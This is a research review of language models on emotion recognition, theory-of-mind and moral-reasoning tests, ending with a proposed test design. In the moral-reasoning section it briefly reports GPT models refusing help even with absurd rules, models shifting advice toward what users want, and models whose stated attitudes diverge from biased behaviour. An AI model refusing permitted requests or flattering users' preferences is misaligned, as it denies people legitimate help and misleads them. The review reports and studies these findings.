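Models seem to find it harder to recognize emotion from voices than from words. *Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?* (2025) tested six models that accept speech, including Gemini 2.5 Pro. They did best when the words alone revealed the emotion, and their accuracy fell sharply when only the sound of the voice did. An overall score for "emotion recognition from speech" could therefore mostly measure how well a model infers emotion from words. These models do receive the sound, so the result suggests that they are weak at using it.

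People don't all hear emotion the same way. In *Beyond One-Size-Fits-All* (2026), Chinese, Indonesian and Japanese listeners adjusted synthetic speech until it matched their own idea of each emotion. Most of their settings differed from values based on American data, and in blind comparisons they preferred speech made with their own settings. Japanese listeners tended to associate negative emotions with less energetic speech and needed stronger expression to hear positive ones. If a test had a single answer key, some of these listeners would get answers wrong by following their own emotional conventions.

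Models' judgments of emotion often fit English-speaking conventions best. *Tears or Cheers?* (2026) found that models judged emotional reactions better in English and Spanish than in Chinese, Japanese or Swahili, and better from text alone than with images. *ArtECulture* (2026) tested how well models predict the emotions that people from Chinese, Arabic and English-speaking cultures associate with images. They were most accurate for the English-speaking culture whatever the language of the prompt, so prompt language can't fully explain the gap.

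Giving the models a knowledge base about the cultures raised every model's accuracy without further training, so at least part of what they lacked was information that can be written down and that a person moving to a new country would also have to learn.

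## Theory of mind

Tests of theory of mind measure whether a respondent can infer what other people know, believe or intend, and most of their items require little bodily experience. A respondent doesn't need to have felt anything to predict where someone will look for her keys. A missing experience is therefore a weaker explanation for failing these tests than for failing to recognise someone's grief.

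### The false-belief task

The story of Anna's keys follows the usual steps:

1. A character puts an object somewhere and so has a true belief about where it is.
2. The character leaves and can't see what happens next.
3. Someone else moves the object, which makes the belief false.
4. The character comes back, and the respondent predicts where they will look.

Anna's belief has to be false because otherwise the respondent could just report where the keys are. Control stories catch some other shortcuts. In the control used in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, the brother would move another object and leave the keys in the drawer. A respondent that always names the last place mentioned fails both stories, so its problem isn't specific to false beliefs. But a respondent that always names the first place passes both. Catching that shortcut requires a story in which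 Anna watches her brother move the keys, so the correct answer is the coat pocket.

To pass, a respondent has to know that people don't see what happens while they are away and that they act on what they last saw. The research on deaf children suggests that people learn this largely through conversation, which is plentiful in a model's training text.

Lacking a human point of view might even help. To predict where someone will look for an object, people have to set aside their own knowledge of where it is, and Strachan and colleagues suggest that this is easier for a system that doesn't have to control a body. In a study in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), GPT-5 assigned a probability of about 0% to a character looking in the object's true location, so its own knowledge didn't distort its answers. But GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, which also lack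 bodies, did worse.

### Why GPT-4 failed the faux pas test

In 2023, Strachan and colleagues gave GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 five tests, covering false beliefs, irony, hints, faux pas and the Strange Stories. 1,907 people took part, including in the follow-up experiments. GPT-4 and people both got nearly everything right on false beliefs. GPT-4 scored higher than people on irony, hints and the Strange Stories, but lower on faux pas.

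In one faux pas story, Jill has just bought curtains for her new house, and Lisa visits and calls them horrible. The respondent is asked whether Lisa knew the curtains were new, and "no" is scored as correct. GPT-4 identified such remarks as hurtful, but it usually answered that the story didn't give enough information to tell what the speaker knew. The two GPT models answered that the speaker did know in only two of 349 responses.

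The researchers considered three explanations. GPT-4 might be unable to infer what the speaker knew, it might generate several possibilities but be unable to rank them, or it might identify the most likely one but avoid committing to it. They then asked GPT-4 whether it was *more likely* that Lisa knew or didn't know. It answered every item correctly, which supports the third explanation.

A model that always answers that the speaker didn't know would also get a perfect score on that version, so the researchers wrote new stories in three variants, in which the speaker seemed not to know, seemed to know, or gave no clue either way. GPT-4's answers shifted with the clues, as people's did. Llama 2 had beaten people on the original test, but its answers barely differed between the variant with no clue and the one in which the speaker seemed to know. Its high score probably came from a bias towards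 saying that people don't know things.

GPT-4's failure was therefore one of performance rather than competence. It could draw the inference, but the original question required more certainty than it would express. Its caution is also defensible, since the story never states what Lisa knew.

Strachan and colleagues suggest that OpenAI's training against unsupported claims made the model cautious. They also suggest that a system without a body has less need to resolve social uncertainty, because it doesn't have to decide whether to approach someone or run away. Lacking a body would be a missing experience, but it doesn't explain the results well. Llama 2 has no body either, yet it never said it was unsure in the three-variant experiment, and GPT-4's performance recovered when the researchers reworded the question.

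### Transparent bags and glass chests

*Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (Ullman, 2023) altered two stories that GPT-3.5 had passed. In one original story, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate" and can't see inside. GPT-3.5 correctly predicted that she would believe the label. In the other, John puts a cat in a basket and leaves, and Mark moves the cat to a box. Each alteration changed the correct answer, but GPT-3.5 still gave the original one.

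Newer models do much better. De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, wrote new stories based on the same alterations, in case models had memorised Ullman's. They tested four reasoning models (GPT-5, a Claude model, DeepSeek R1 and Grok-3-mini), which work through a problem in writing before they answer. The last column of the table averages the four models' scores on two items per alteration.

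| Alteration | Depends on what someone can see? | Probability GPT-3.5 gave the wrong answer | Reasoning models' average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sam's bag is transparent | Yes | 95% | 94% |
| Sam can't read | No | 98% | 81% |
| A trusted friend has told Sam what is in the bag | No | 97% | 94% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | No | 87% | 88% |
| The cat's containers are transparent | Yes | 94% | 13% |
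| The cat is on the containers instead of in them | Yes | 97% | 0% |
| Mark tells John that he will move the cat | No | 97% | 100% |
| The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | No | 99% | Not tested |

Three explanations of such failures make different predictions. If a model lacks the capacity and just follows the usual script, it should fail whenever the script gives the wrong answer, whatever the alteration. If its physical knowledge is weak, it should fail the stories about glass but pass the one about the friend's warning, and it should also struggle when asked directly whether a glass box hides its contents. If the alterations add some other auxiliary demand, such as misleading wording, the model should pass when researchers remove that demand, and people may have trouble with it too.

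GPT-3.5 failed all eight. Predicting that Mark will look for the cat where he put it requires no knowledge of glass, so weak physical knowledge can't be the main explanation, and a missing capacity fits better. Ullman compares GPT-3.5 to a machine that answers 100 problems like 5 × 5 correctly but fails on 213 × 261, and so hasn't learned to multiply even though its average is over 99%.

Some evidence also points to auxiliary demands. When Strachan and colleagues gave 757 people similarly altered tasks, the people failed half of them too, though GPT models did worse. GPT-3.5 was also sensitive to irrelevant formatting. When Ullman asked what Sam would be delighted to eat from the transparent bag, the model correctly favoured popcorn, but an accidental extra space in the prompt switched its answer to chocolate.

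Describing a scene in words can mislead readers. *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025) points out that readers expect a writer to mention only what matters. Someone who watched Sam pick up a clear bag of popcorn could ignore the label, but a reader may wonder why the story mentions it.

#### Is knowing about glass part of theory of mind?

In *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024) changed the transparent-bag story step by step to find out where models went wrong. Models often failed to infer that someone who sees a transparent container will recognise what is in it. Hu and colleagues would hesitate to blame poor theory of mind if a respondent failed because it didn't know what "transparent" meant.

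That seems right for the fact about plastic, which is physics. But inferring "Sam believes there is popcorn" from "Sam sees popcorn" is a basic part of theory of mind. A model that has the information that the bag is transparent and still doesn't make this inference lacks part of the capacity itself.

The reasoning models did badly on only two alterations, both of which let John see the cat as he walks in. De Haan and colleagues suggest that these stories require picturing the room, which people do so easily that they forget it is a skill. Their suggestion is close to a missing-experience explanation, and the models' success with the friend's warning fits it.

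However, the same models nearly always passed the story about the transparent bag, so they can use the fact that transparent things reveal their contents. In the summary of its reasoning, Claude also called one of the "on" stories a classic false-belief task, which suggests it recognised the familiar plot and overlooked the change. If a model has trouble picturing the room, it should succeed once the story says that John can see the cat from the door. If it is following a script, it may still fail, as GPT-3.5 did even when John looked carefully around the room.

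Claude averaged 71% across all 14 items with reasoning on and 50% with it off, so some of the errors came from answering without reasoning first. The set of items is small, and all of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so current models may not show the two remaining failures.

### Matching people's answers or their computation

According to Hu and colleagues, researchers disagree about whether models have theory of mind partly because they mean different things by it. Some mean that a model gives the same answers as people, and others that it reaches those answers by the same computation. Most of the favourable evidence concerns answers, while researchers use altered stories to try to test the computation.

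Hu and colleagues prefer to study computation because nobody can test every behaviour that theory of mind makes possible. They also worry that companies will train models on the test items those models fail, which could raise the scores without changing the computation.

Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026) examined the computation directly in two open models, Qwen2.5-14B and Gemma-2-27B, in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*. They ran a model on pairs of matched stories. In one pair, Alice sees a food truck move to another street in one story and misses the move in the other. They then copied the output of one attention head, a component that carries information between parts of the text, from one run into the other and measured how much the answer changed.

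One group of attention heads responded when a belief no longer matched the world, and a later group retrieved the answer. In Qwen, the first group also responded when a photograph was out of date and when a Python program had kept an old copy of a list. Across heads, the effects for beliefs correlated at 0.76 with those for photographs and at 0.90 with those for code. Adjusting these heads with a signal from the photograph stories shifted the model's answers about beliefs slightly more than adjusting them with a signal from the belief stories did.

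In people, by contrast, one brain region responds much more strongly to false beliefs than to outdated photographs. The models therefore seem to give the same answers as people here but compute them differently. However, Sahin and colleagues used simple stories and can't rule out that the models also have mechanisms specific to beliefs.

*Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion from a training experiment. Small models trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, became accurate on theory of mind benchmarks, but their written reasoning became shorter and less meaningful.

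A different computation can still amount to a real capacity if it works in new situations, as Millière and Rathkopf argue about addition. A general way of noticing that a record is out of date seems useful for tracking beliefs, and it doesn't require a body. But the three settings that Sahin and colleagues used can't show whether it would work in a long conversation where several people learn different things at different times.

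### Predicting people and adapting to them

Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Position: Theory of Mind Benchmarks are Broken for Large Language Models*, criticise most benchmarks for testing only whether a model can predict what others will do. They call this literal theory of mind, and distinguish it from functional theory of mind, the ability to adapt to others' behaviour. Someone who knows that a colleague hates phone calls but still phones her shows the first ability without the second. Many open models in their study predicted behaviour well but struggled to adapt, even to partners who followed very simple rules. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* connects this with a wider "knowing-doing gap", in which what models say doesn't reliably predict what they do.

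Later experiments suggest the gap has narrowed for some models. Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, had people and models play repeated games against computer programs. In one game, an employee decides whether to work or shirk while the employer decides whether to inspect. GPT-5 earned about as much as people did. GPT-4.1 shirked about 95% of the time and earned less, but it matched people when the researchers asked it to predict the employer's move before choosing. Like GPT-4 on faux pas, it seems to have had an ability it didn't use unprompted.

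Higher earnings don't prove better mind-reading, though, because Gemini 2.0 Flash also earned more when it had to predict first, and its predictions were worse than chance. The evidence for GPT-5 is stronger. In a version of rock-paper-scissors, it scored higher than people against all three opponents. It also did better as the opponents' reasoning became more sophisticated, while people did slightly worse.

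*Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, 2026) reversed the false-belief task by having models move characters and objects between rooms so that someone ended up with a particular true or false belief. GPT-5 succeeded on about 80% of the tasks and was the only one of six models to outperform the human participants. For false beliefs, Claude Sonnet 4.5's odds of success were about eight times as high when it only had to answer questions about equivalent stories. GPT-5 did about equally well in both formats, but the story's setting, such as a hotel or a hospital, affected its results more than people's, even though setting shouldn't matter when tracking beliefs.

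Unequal knowledge remains difficult for many models. *Beyond Sally-Anne* (Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues, 2026) describes a game in which two players, each with a profession, must pick the same word from a list of four without communicating. Suppose the players are a baker and a carpenter, and the words are "dough", "chisel", "apron" and "day". If both know each other's job, "apron" is the natural choice, since it fits both jobs. If only the baker knows the other's job, she should pick "chisel", because the carpenter has no reason to think of baking. If neither knows, both should pick "day", which has nothing to do with either job.

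Gemini 3.1 Pro almost always found the expected word in the first two situations but did poorly in the third unless prompted to think about what the other player knew. Most of the other 13 models found the expected word only about 20–30% of the time when one player knew more. They often treated their private knowledge as shared, which is a failure of theory of mind and has no obvious link to lacking a body. But Rocca and colleagues worked out the expected words by argument, and real bakers and carpenters might not always choose them.

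The worst results come from *EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026), in which models work together in a simulated house with private information and limited communication. On the hard tasks, none of seven leading models reliably succeeded across three attempts, though they answered 45% of direct questions about beliefs correctly. The researchers traced 93% of the failures they sampled to poor coordination, such as withholding information that a partner needed or ignoring what the partner could do. This suggests that lacking a body was not the main cause of failure, even though the tasks involve moving around a house.

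## Moral reasoning

Knowing what other people believe and want doesn't settle how anyone ought to treat them. Tests of moral reasoning cover this further question, but they tend to mix four things. Suppose Ines promised her mother never to read her diaries. Her mother has since died, and a cousin asks Ines to look in them for his father's name. Ines may:

- know the relevant norms, such as that people should keep their promises
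- apply them to this case, by working out whether the promise still binds her and whether the cousin's need outweighs it
- give reasons for her decision
- be moved by those reasons, so that she acts on them even if nobody would find out

In *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, the philosopher Lazar distinguishes understanding reasons from being disposed to act on them. Someone may know the right thing to do and not want to do it, or do it without being able to explain why.

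Philosophers have long disputed whether human experience is part of moral reasoning. Sentimentalists such as David Hume base moral judgment on feelings, while rationalists such as Immanuel Kant base it on reason. *Moral evaluations*, a set of lecture notes by Moore and Gottlieb, describes sympathy-based accounts, in which people judge an action by trying to sympathise with whoever did it, and reason-based accounts, in which they ask whether anyone could act on the principle behind it.

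| | Role of human experience | Sentimentalist answer | Rationalist answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowing norms | The usual way to learn them, for example by being scolded | A respondent without feelings can know what people condemn, but only as an outsider | Understanding the norm is enough |
| Applying them | Being vulnerable or having a family helps people notice what matters | People detect a wrong by feeling for those involved | People work out which facts the principle makes relevant |
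| Giving reasons | Some reasons mention guilt or grief, which a respondent can learn about from others | Reasons often justify a verdict that feeling has already reached | Reasons are the core of moral judgment |
| Being moved | Guilt, disgust and concern are common motives | Feeling is part of the capacity, because reason alone moves nobody | A stable disposition to act on reasons is enough |

The two sides disagree most about the last row. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that current models lack moral competence if the term requires motivation, responsibility and concern for others, and no score on a written test could change that conclusion.

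Lazar asks whether a morally competent AI without feelings would refute sentimentalism. Such an AI would refute the claim that nobody can reach good verdicts without feelings of their own. But a sentimentalist could reply that the model learned its verdicts from people who have feelings, much as a colour-blind decorator can learn from customers which colours clash. Lazar also raises the possibility that models' moral judgments depend on internal circuits that work like emotions, which might support sentimentalism.

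### The Moral Foundations Questionnaire

Respondents to the Moral Foundations Questionnaire report what matters to them morally. It covers five "foundations": care, fairness, loyalty to one's group, respect for authority, and purity. On 15 items, respondents rate how relevant a consideration is to their judgments of right and wrong, and on another 15 they rate how much they agree with a statement. Each answer is worth 0 to 5 points, so the six items on each foundation give a score from 0 to 30.

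Models often decline to answer items about purity and loyalty, concepts that seem to presuppose a body and a group. But few of these items require the respondent itself to have a body or belong to a group.

| Item, paraphrased | Foundation | What the respondent needs | How a respondent without a human life could answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| I take pride in my country's past | Loyalty | A country | It can only say that the item doesn't apply |
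| People should stand by relatives who have done wrong | Loyalty | An idea of what families expect | By stating a view about how people should behave |
| As a soldier, I would obey orders I disagreed with | Authority | The ability to imagine the situation | By predicting its own behaviour, which researchers could check in a simulation |
| Whether someone did something disgusting | Purity | Knowledge of what people find disgusting | By reporting whether this changes its verdicts, which researchers could check with matched cases |
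| Chastity is a valuable virtue | Purity | An idea of what chastity is | By stating a view |

Only the item about national pride clearly requires the respondent to belong to a group, and none of the six purity items mentions the respondent's own body. A sentimentalist would object that a model that calls an act disgusting without feeling disgust is only reporting other people's reactions. If so, the answer shouldn't be taken as the model's own moral judgment, but the model can still answer the item.

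A single item that doesn't apply to a model can change how its score compares with people's. *Moral Foundations Questionnaire* (Graham, Haidt and Nosek, 2008) gives an average loyalty score of 16.0 for politically moderate Americans. A model that answers 3 to all six loyalty items scores 18, which is above that average. If it instead answers 0 to the item about national pride, it scores 15, which is below it.

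The questionnaire also has no reversed items, so its scores can't separate moral views from response bias. Pellert and colleagues found that several early language models scored higher than moderate Americans on authority, loyalty and purity, a pattern associated with conservatives. A respondent that answered 3 to every item would score 18 on each foundation, which would also put it above the moderates on only those three. Whatever the cause, having no body evidently didn't lower these models' purity scores.

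Even people's answers depend partly on the type of item. In *Measuring Morality*, Wormley, Scott and colleagues (2023) analysed data from 464,229 people and found that the five-foundation structure fitted much better once they allowed for the difference between relevance items and agreement items.

### The Defining Issues Test

The psychologist James Rest developed the Defining Issues Test in the 1970s. It uses dilemmas such as whether a man should steal a drug to save his wife. Respondents say what he should do, rate the importance of 12 considerations, and rank the top four. The questions are about someone else's situation, so respondents don't have to describe their own lives.

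The scoring does depend on human lives, however, because it is based on Lawrence Kohlberg's theory that people's moral thinking develops in stages, from fear of punishment, through concern for approval and law, to principles that could justify the law itself. The considerations in this table are invented examples that follow his three levels.

| Consideration | Level | Human experience it draws on | How a respondent without that experience could judge it |
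|---|---|---|---|
| Would he go to prison? | Preconventional | Fear of punishment | From knowing how prison affects people |
| Wouldn't any loving husband steal it? | Conventional | Marriage and kinship | From knowing what spouses expect of each other |
| Can a society survive if people break its laws? | Conventional | Living under laws | From history and argument |
| Can a right to property outweigh a life? | Postconventional | Very little | By argument |

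In the usual scoring, the four top-ranked considerations earn four, three, two and one points, in that order. The main score is the percentage of these points that go to postconventional considerations. If only a respondent's first and second choices in a dilemma are postconventional, the score for that dilemma is 7 out of 10 points, or 70%.

Lacking a human life could raise a model's score, because the most abstract considerations earn the points. A respondent that has never loved anyone or feared prison has less reason to rank love or the risk of prison highly. The psychologist Carol Gilligan criticised Kohlberg's theory for undervaluing care for particular people, so a high score might even reflect a gap in moral understanding.

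*Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) found a similar problem in models' written explanations. Thirteen models, regardless of size, overwhelmingly used the language of Kohlberg's two highest stages, which is roughly the reverse of the pattern in people. Some models gave justifications that didn't match the actions they chose. People are supposed to develop such language over years, but a model can learn the language of every stage from the same training text, so its "stage" is weak evidence of how it reasons.

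Rest anticipated part of this problem by including statements that sound lofty but mean nothing. *Evaluating ChatGPT’s moral competence in health care-related ethical problems* used a different kind of test, Georg Lind's Moral Competence Test. Respondents rate arguments on both sides of two dilemmas, and score well if they rate good arguments highly even when they disagree with the conclusion. This separates the quality of their reasoning from their opinions, but which arguments count as good still depends on Kohlberg's stages.

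### Scores that don't match behaviour

Jung and colleagues tested whether questionnaire scores predict what models do. They gave 17 models the Moral Foundations Questionnaire and tests of sexism and racism, then a practical task related to each test.

| Test | Practical task | Behaviour measured |
|---|---|---|
| Ambivalent Sexism Inventory | Write reference letters for 24 men and 24 women | Gender-stereotyped wording |
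| Symbolic Racism 2000 Scale | Recommend neighbourhoods in ten US cities to white and Black users | Better-off neighbourhoods for white users |
| Moral Foundations Questionnaire | Give advice on 227 dilemmas | Advice that favours a given foundation |

Reliability was moderate. When the researchers reworded the items, most models were about as consistent as 144 people who answered both versions. Reversing the order of the answer options reduced consistency more. Qwen 2.5 7B kept only 19% of its answers on the sexism test, and Gemma 3 1B kept none on the racism test.

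Scores on the tests did correlate with each other as they do in people. For example, models that scored higher on sexism also tended to score higher on racism (a correlation of 0.47). A researcher who looked only at these correlations might have concluded that the tests were valid.

But the scores were at best weakly related to behaviour, and for sexism and racism the correlations were negative. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a low sexism score but wrote the most stereotyped letters of the 16 models in this comparison. Larger models within a family tended to score as less racist but favour white users more. In the Qwen 2.5 family, the gap between the neighbourhoods recommended to white and Black users rose from 0.86 for the smallest model to 3.21 for the largest, on an index of income, rent, poverty and similar measures.

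Some of the mismatch may come from the practical tasks. The researchers' list of "communal" words, which they treat as stereotypically female, includes "him" and "her" but not "his". "Her work" therefore counts as communal and "his work" doesn't, so a letter about a woman would look more stereotyped than an otherwise identical letter about a man. Models also differed little in some of their moral advice. They favoured authority in 23% to 34% of the relevant dilemmas, and such a narrow range makes a strong correlation hard to find. Neither problem affects the racism result.

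Missing experience can't explain these results on its own, because all the models lack a sex, a race and a body. Most of the test items also express general opinions, such as that women are too easily offended, which a respondent can reject without having been a woman or met one.

Experience might still matter indirectly. A person's questionnaire answers and behaviour may both come from attitudes formed over many years, while a model may have no single attitude behind both. That would explain a correlation near zero better than a negative one. Jung and colleagues suggest that blunt questions about women or race trigger safety training that a request for a reference letter doesn't. They also suspect that the fixed answer options contribute to the mismatch, since people mostly use models in open-ended conversation. On either explanation, the sexism test has poor validity, because a low score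 is weak evidence that a model will treat women fairly.

### Acceptable verdicts and moral competence

Most researchers test whether a model gives acceptable answers. *Beyond Verdicts*, by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 and found that all but one scored verdicts, while only 48% asked for justifications. Three papers tested whether a model can identify when it needs more information.

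In a 2026 paper in *Nature*, Julia Haas of Google DeepMind and colleagues apply the distinction between performance and competence to morality. On their account, a morally competent model gives appropriate answers because of morally relevant considerations. According to UAB Reporter (2026), a university news site, they propose that testers write new cases that models can't have memorised, vary the wording and format, and change one detail at a time. For example, the verdict on a lie should depend on whether it is part of planning a surprise party, but not on the day of the week someone tells it.

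Moore and Gottlieb's lecture notes include a pair of cases that could help separate missing capacities from missing human experiences. An infertile man's father agrees to help the couple have a child. In one version, he insists on sleeping with his son's wife and asks her to keep it secret. In the other, he donates sperm through a clinic with everyone's informed consent. A model that condemns both equally may be reacting to a resemblance to incest instead of to the deception. People who rely on disgust could make the same mistake, so a lack of disgust might be an advantage.

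#### Does the verdict depend on the right things?

Tennant, Henke and colleagues (2026) carried out part of this programme in *Normative Robustness as a Frontier for Non-Verifiable Reasoning in LLMs*, a study led by Google DeepMind. They simulated 48,000 conversations about 200 dilemmas with Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 Pro. An AI judge rated each model's advice from −1 ("definitely do not do it") to 1 ("definitely do it"). The researchers checked only whether each verdict changed when it should, not whether it was correct.

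Remarks about the weather had no effect on the advice, and relevant new facts moved it by up to 0.66 points on average. But presenting the same two considerations in the opposite order reversed the advice in 13–22% of cases, depending on the model, and spreading them over two messages instead of one reversed it in 10–24%. When users said what they wanted to do, the GPT and Gemini models moved towards that choice by 0.04 to 0.13 points on average and tended to produce arguments for it, while Claude showed no significant shift.

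These reversals are evidence against competence, and again a missing experience can't explain them, because the model and the dilemma stay the same. However, Tennant and colleagues had no human comparison group, and order affects people's moral judgments too. Tennant and colleagues also note that a user who raises an objection late in a conversation may seem to be leaning towards it, so some of the order effect could come from a reasonable inference about the user's view.

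Lazar describes a test of whether models recognise when a rule doesn't deserve obedience. Users asked for help getting around rules, some of which were unjust or absurd. GPT models refused at nearly the same high rate in every condition, while Grok agreed to help with many clearly harmful requests. Claude and Gemini distinguished the cases better. Lazar blames how developers train models to follow rules, and this explanation fits the differences between companies.

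#### Can models find the relevant considerations?

Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, divide moral competence into noticing morally relevant features, weighing them, linking them to reasons, reaching a coherent judgment and recognising missing information. According to Lazar, judges in that study rated models' analyses of 12 short cases at least as highly as people's, but the models compared less well with people when the cases contained irrelevant detail. In a later test with 1,000 cases, his group found that such detail barely affected which features capable models picked out.

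Scale AI's *MoReBench* scores models' reasoning about 1,000 moral scenarios, using criteria written by philosophers. Leading models' analyses met only about 60–75% of these criteria. The results are largely uncorrelated with scores in maths and coding, which suggests that the benchmark measures more than general ability.

Zhu and Lazar (2026) argue in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* that the comparison was unfair because the philosophers had listed criteria while the models had written open-ended analyses. When three leading models also wrote lists, they covered 83.6–89.0% of the philosophers' considerations. 44% of the human rubrics also broke the benchmark's own rule about generality, and rewriting them raised the models' original scores by an average of 18.4 points, so part of the apparent deficit came from the test.

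But the new task may be too easy. Mistral 7B, a small early model, covered 85.7% of the philosophers' considerations, more than Gemini 2.5 Pro's 83.6%. Mistral's open-ended analyses scored only 54.1%, compared with Gemini's 71.9%. Listing considerations seems to show that a model knows which norms might matter, but the open-ended task is better evidence of whether it can apply them.

#### Do the judgments fit together?

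A respondent that considers lying worse than stealing, and stealing worse than breaking a promise, should also consider lying worse than breaking a promise. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) proposes testing whether a model's choices fit such a ranking, without requiring any particular order. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) also favours testing structure before comparing a model with people, because people hold different values. These tests don't depend on having lived a human life, but passing them isn't enough, because a respondent that always considered rudeness to a king worse than murder would also be consistent.

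### Which people set the standard?

Human moral answers vary by culture, so there is no single human norm. PsyPost (2024) describes research that used a revised Moral Foundations Questionnaire with 3,902 people in 19 countries. Purity was the foundation most strongly related to culture, and people endorsed it more in societies that were less Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic. The revised questionnaire splits fairness into equality and proportionality, and Jung and colleagues say this split worked better across cultures.

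Answers also vary within a country. Graham and colleagues report that American liberals score much lower than moderates on loyalty, authority and purity. A model with a purity score of 8 might therefore resemble many liberal Americans. They have bodies and feel disgust, so the model's low score would not be evidence that it lacks a capacity or a human experience.

Snoswell and colleagues found that 75% of the papers they surveyed compared models with some reference standard, and that almost all the theoretical frameworks were Western. Haas and colleagues suggest a global effort to develop culturally specific tests. Lazar's group instead asks whether an answer is well reasoned and falls within a socially acceptable range, though someone still has to decide which society's standards define that range.

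Cultural variation is less of a problem for tests of knowledge. Researchers can ask a model how people in a particular country would judge an act, then check its answer against a survey of people there. A model that gets this wrong lacks knowledge of that country's norms, as a foreign visitor might. The survey can't show whether the model's own verdict is right, because a majority can be wrong about a moral question.

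## Designing tests that tell the two kinds of failure apart

Psychologists designed most tests of social cognition to measure how well someone does, not to explain why they fail. Researchers who want to know whether a model lacks a capacity or an experience have to build that question into the test before they collect any answers. One way to do this has seven steps:

1. Define the capacity by what a respondent can do, without mentioning how people do it.
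2. Rate every item for the experience it presupposes.
3. Write matched items that differ only in that experience.
4. Give the respondent the missing information and test it again.
5. Include situations that are new to both people and models.
6. Test people who lack the experience.
7. Compare the wrong answers as well as the scores.

### Defining the capacity

If researchers define cognitive empathy as imagining oneself in another person's place, a model may fail by definition, because nobody knows whether it imagines anything. They could instead define it as working out what someone feels from their situation, well enough to predict what that person will do next. This definition leaves the method open, as Millière and Rathkopf recommend, but is still hard to meet. For example, a respondent that only associates funerals with sadness would misjudge a widow who laughs at one.

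Lin (2026), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, similarly advises researchers to preserve a trait's role in psychological theory but remove questionnaire wording that presupposes a body, feelings or a life story. In a language model, for example, conscientiousness could mean following instructions carefully and organising answers well, but not effortful self-discipline. Lin would name the result after the behaviour, as in "response-organization tendency", until researchers have shown that the measurements are equivalent.

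Anyone who counts sharing a feeling as part of empathy can still follow the remaining steps, but only to test the other parts of empathy.

### Rating items for the experience they presuppose

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) introduced ADeLe, a method that uses written rubrics to rate how much of each ability a test item demands. According to Microsoft's *ADeLe*, scoring tasks and models on the same abilities lets researchers explain failures and predict results on new tasks.

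Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026), in *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks*, applied the method to 18 capabilities. They had two models, GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Flash, rate almost 20,000 benchmark items from 0 (the item doesn't require the capability) to 5 (it requires a very high level). They dropped two capabilities because the models' ratings for them were almost unrelated. For the other 16, the rank correlations between the models' ratings ranged from 0.38 to 0.81.

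A scale for presupposed experience could have four levels:

| Level | Role of the experience | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The item involves no particular experience | Anna looks for her keys |
| 1 | The item mentions an experience that doesn't affect the answer | Anna has a headache while she looks for her keys |
| 2 | The answer depends on something people often write about | A speaker's heart races before a talk |
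| 3 | The answer depends on something people rarely write about | How a cup feels against a numb lip |

If a missing experience causes a model's failures, they should cluster at level 3. Raters might disagree about which level an item belongs to, as Plisiecki and colleagues' raters did when judging how much items depended on the human world. A narrower question may help, such as whether someone who had never had the sensation or heard it described could still answer the item. Researchers can drop the items on which raters still disagree.

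People should do this rating, even though Prunty and colleagues used models. A model that hasn't learned that a tight throat can be a sign of grief may not detect that the answer depends on that link.

Demands also tend to occur together. Hard items in Prunty and colleagues' collection often needed many abilities at once, which made it difficult to tell which one a model lacked, so the researchers merged the 16 capabilities into eight. An empathy test would have the same problem if its stories about bodily experience also needed the most reasoning. *General Scales* suggests that the combinations missing from its items are uncommon rather than impossible, so researchers can write the items they need.

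### A two-by-two example

In this invented test, researchers separately vary how much reasoning and how much bodily experience each story requires. In every story, Rosa is reading a letter from her late father.

| Reasoning | Experience | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Rosa folds up the letter and asks her sister to finish it |
| High | Low | Rosa doesn't know that her sister has removed the page in which their father forgives her for a quarrel |
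| Low | High | Rosa's throat goes tight and she stops reading |
| High | High | Rosa doesn't know about the missing page, and the main clue to her feelings is a sinking stomach |

The researchers write 100 stories of each of the four kinds and adjust them until people get about 92% right on every kind. They then test three models.

| Reasoning | Experience | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
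| Low | Low | 92% | 92% | 92% |
| High | Low | 90% | 58% | 76% |
| Low | High | 61% | 90% | 75% |
| High | High | 59% | 57% | 40% |

Model A's results point to a missing experience. Bodily clues lower its score by 31 percentage points, whether the reasoning is easy (92 − 61) or hard (90 − 59), while harder reasoning lowers it by only 2. With 100 stories of each kind, the 31-point gap has a standard error of about 6, so it is very unlikely to be chance, though the 2-point gap could easily be.

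Model B's results point to a missing capacity. Its score drops by 34 points on harder reasoning when the stories have no bodily clues and by 33 when they do, while adding bodily clues lowers it by only 1 or 2. Lack of a body is a poor explanation for these failures, because the model does just as badly on stories that don't require bodily experience.

Model C's results fit more than one explanation. Harder reasoning alone lowers its score by 16 points and bodily clues alone lower it by 17, but together they lower it by 52. The model may partly lack both the capacity and the experience. Or, if the more demanding stories are also longer, it may have a single weakness, such as losing track of long stories. Adding irrelevant sentences to the simplest stories would test whether length alone lowers its score.

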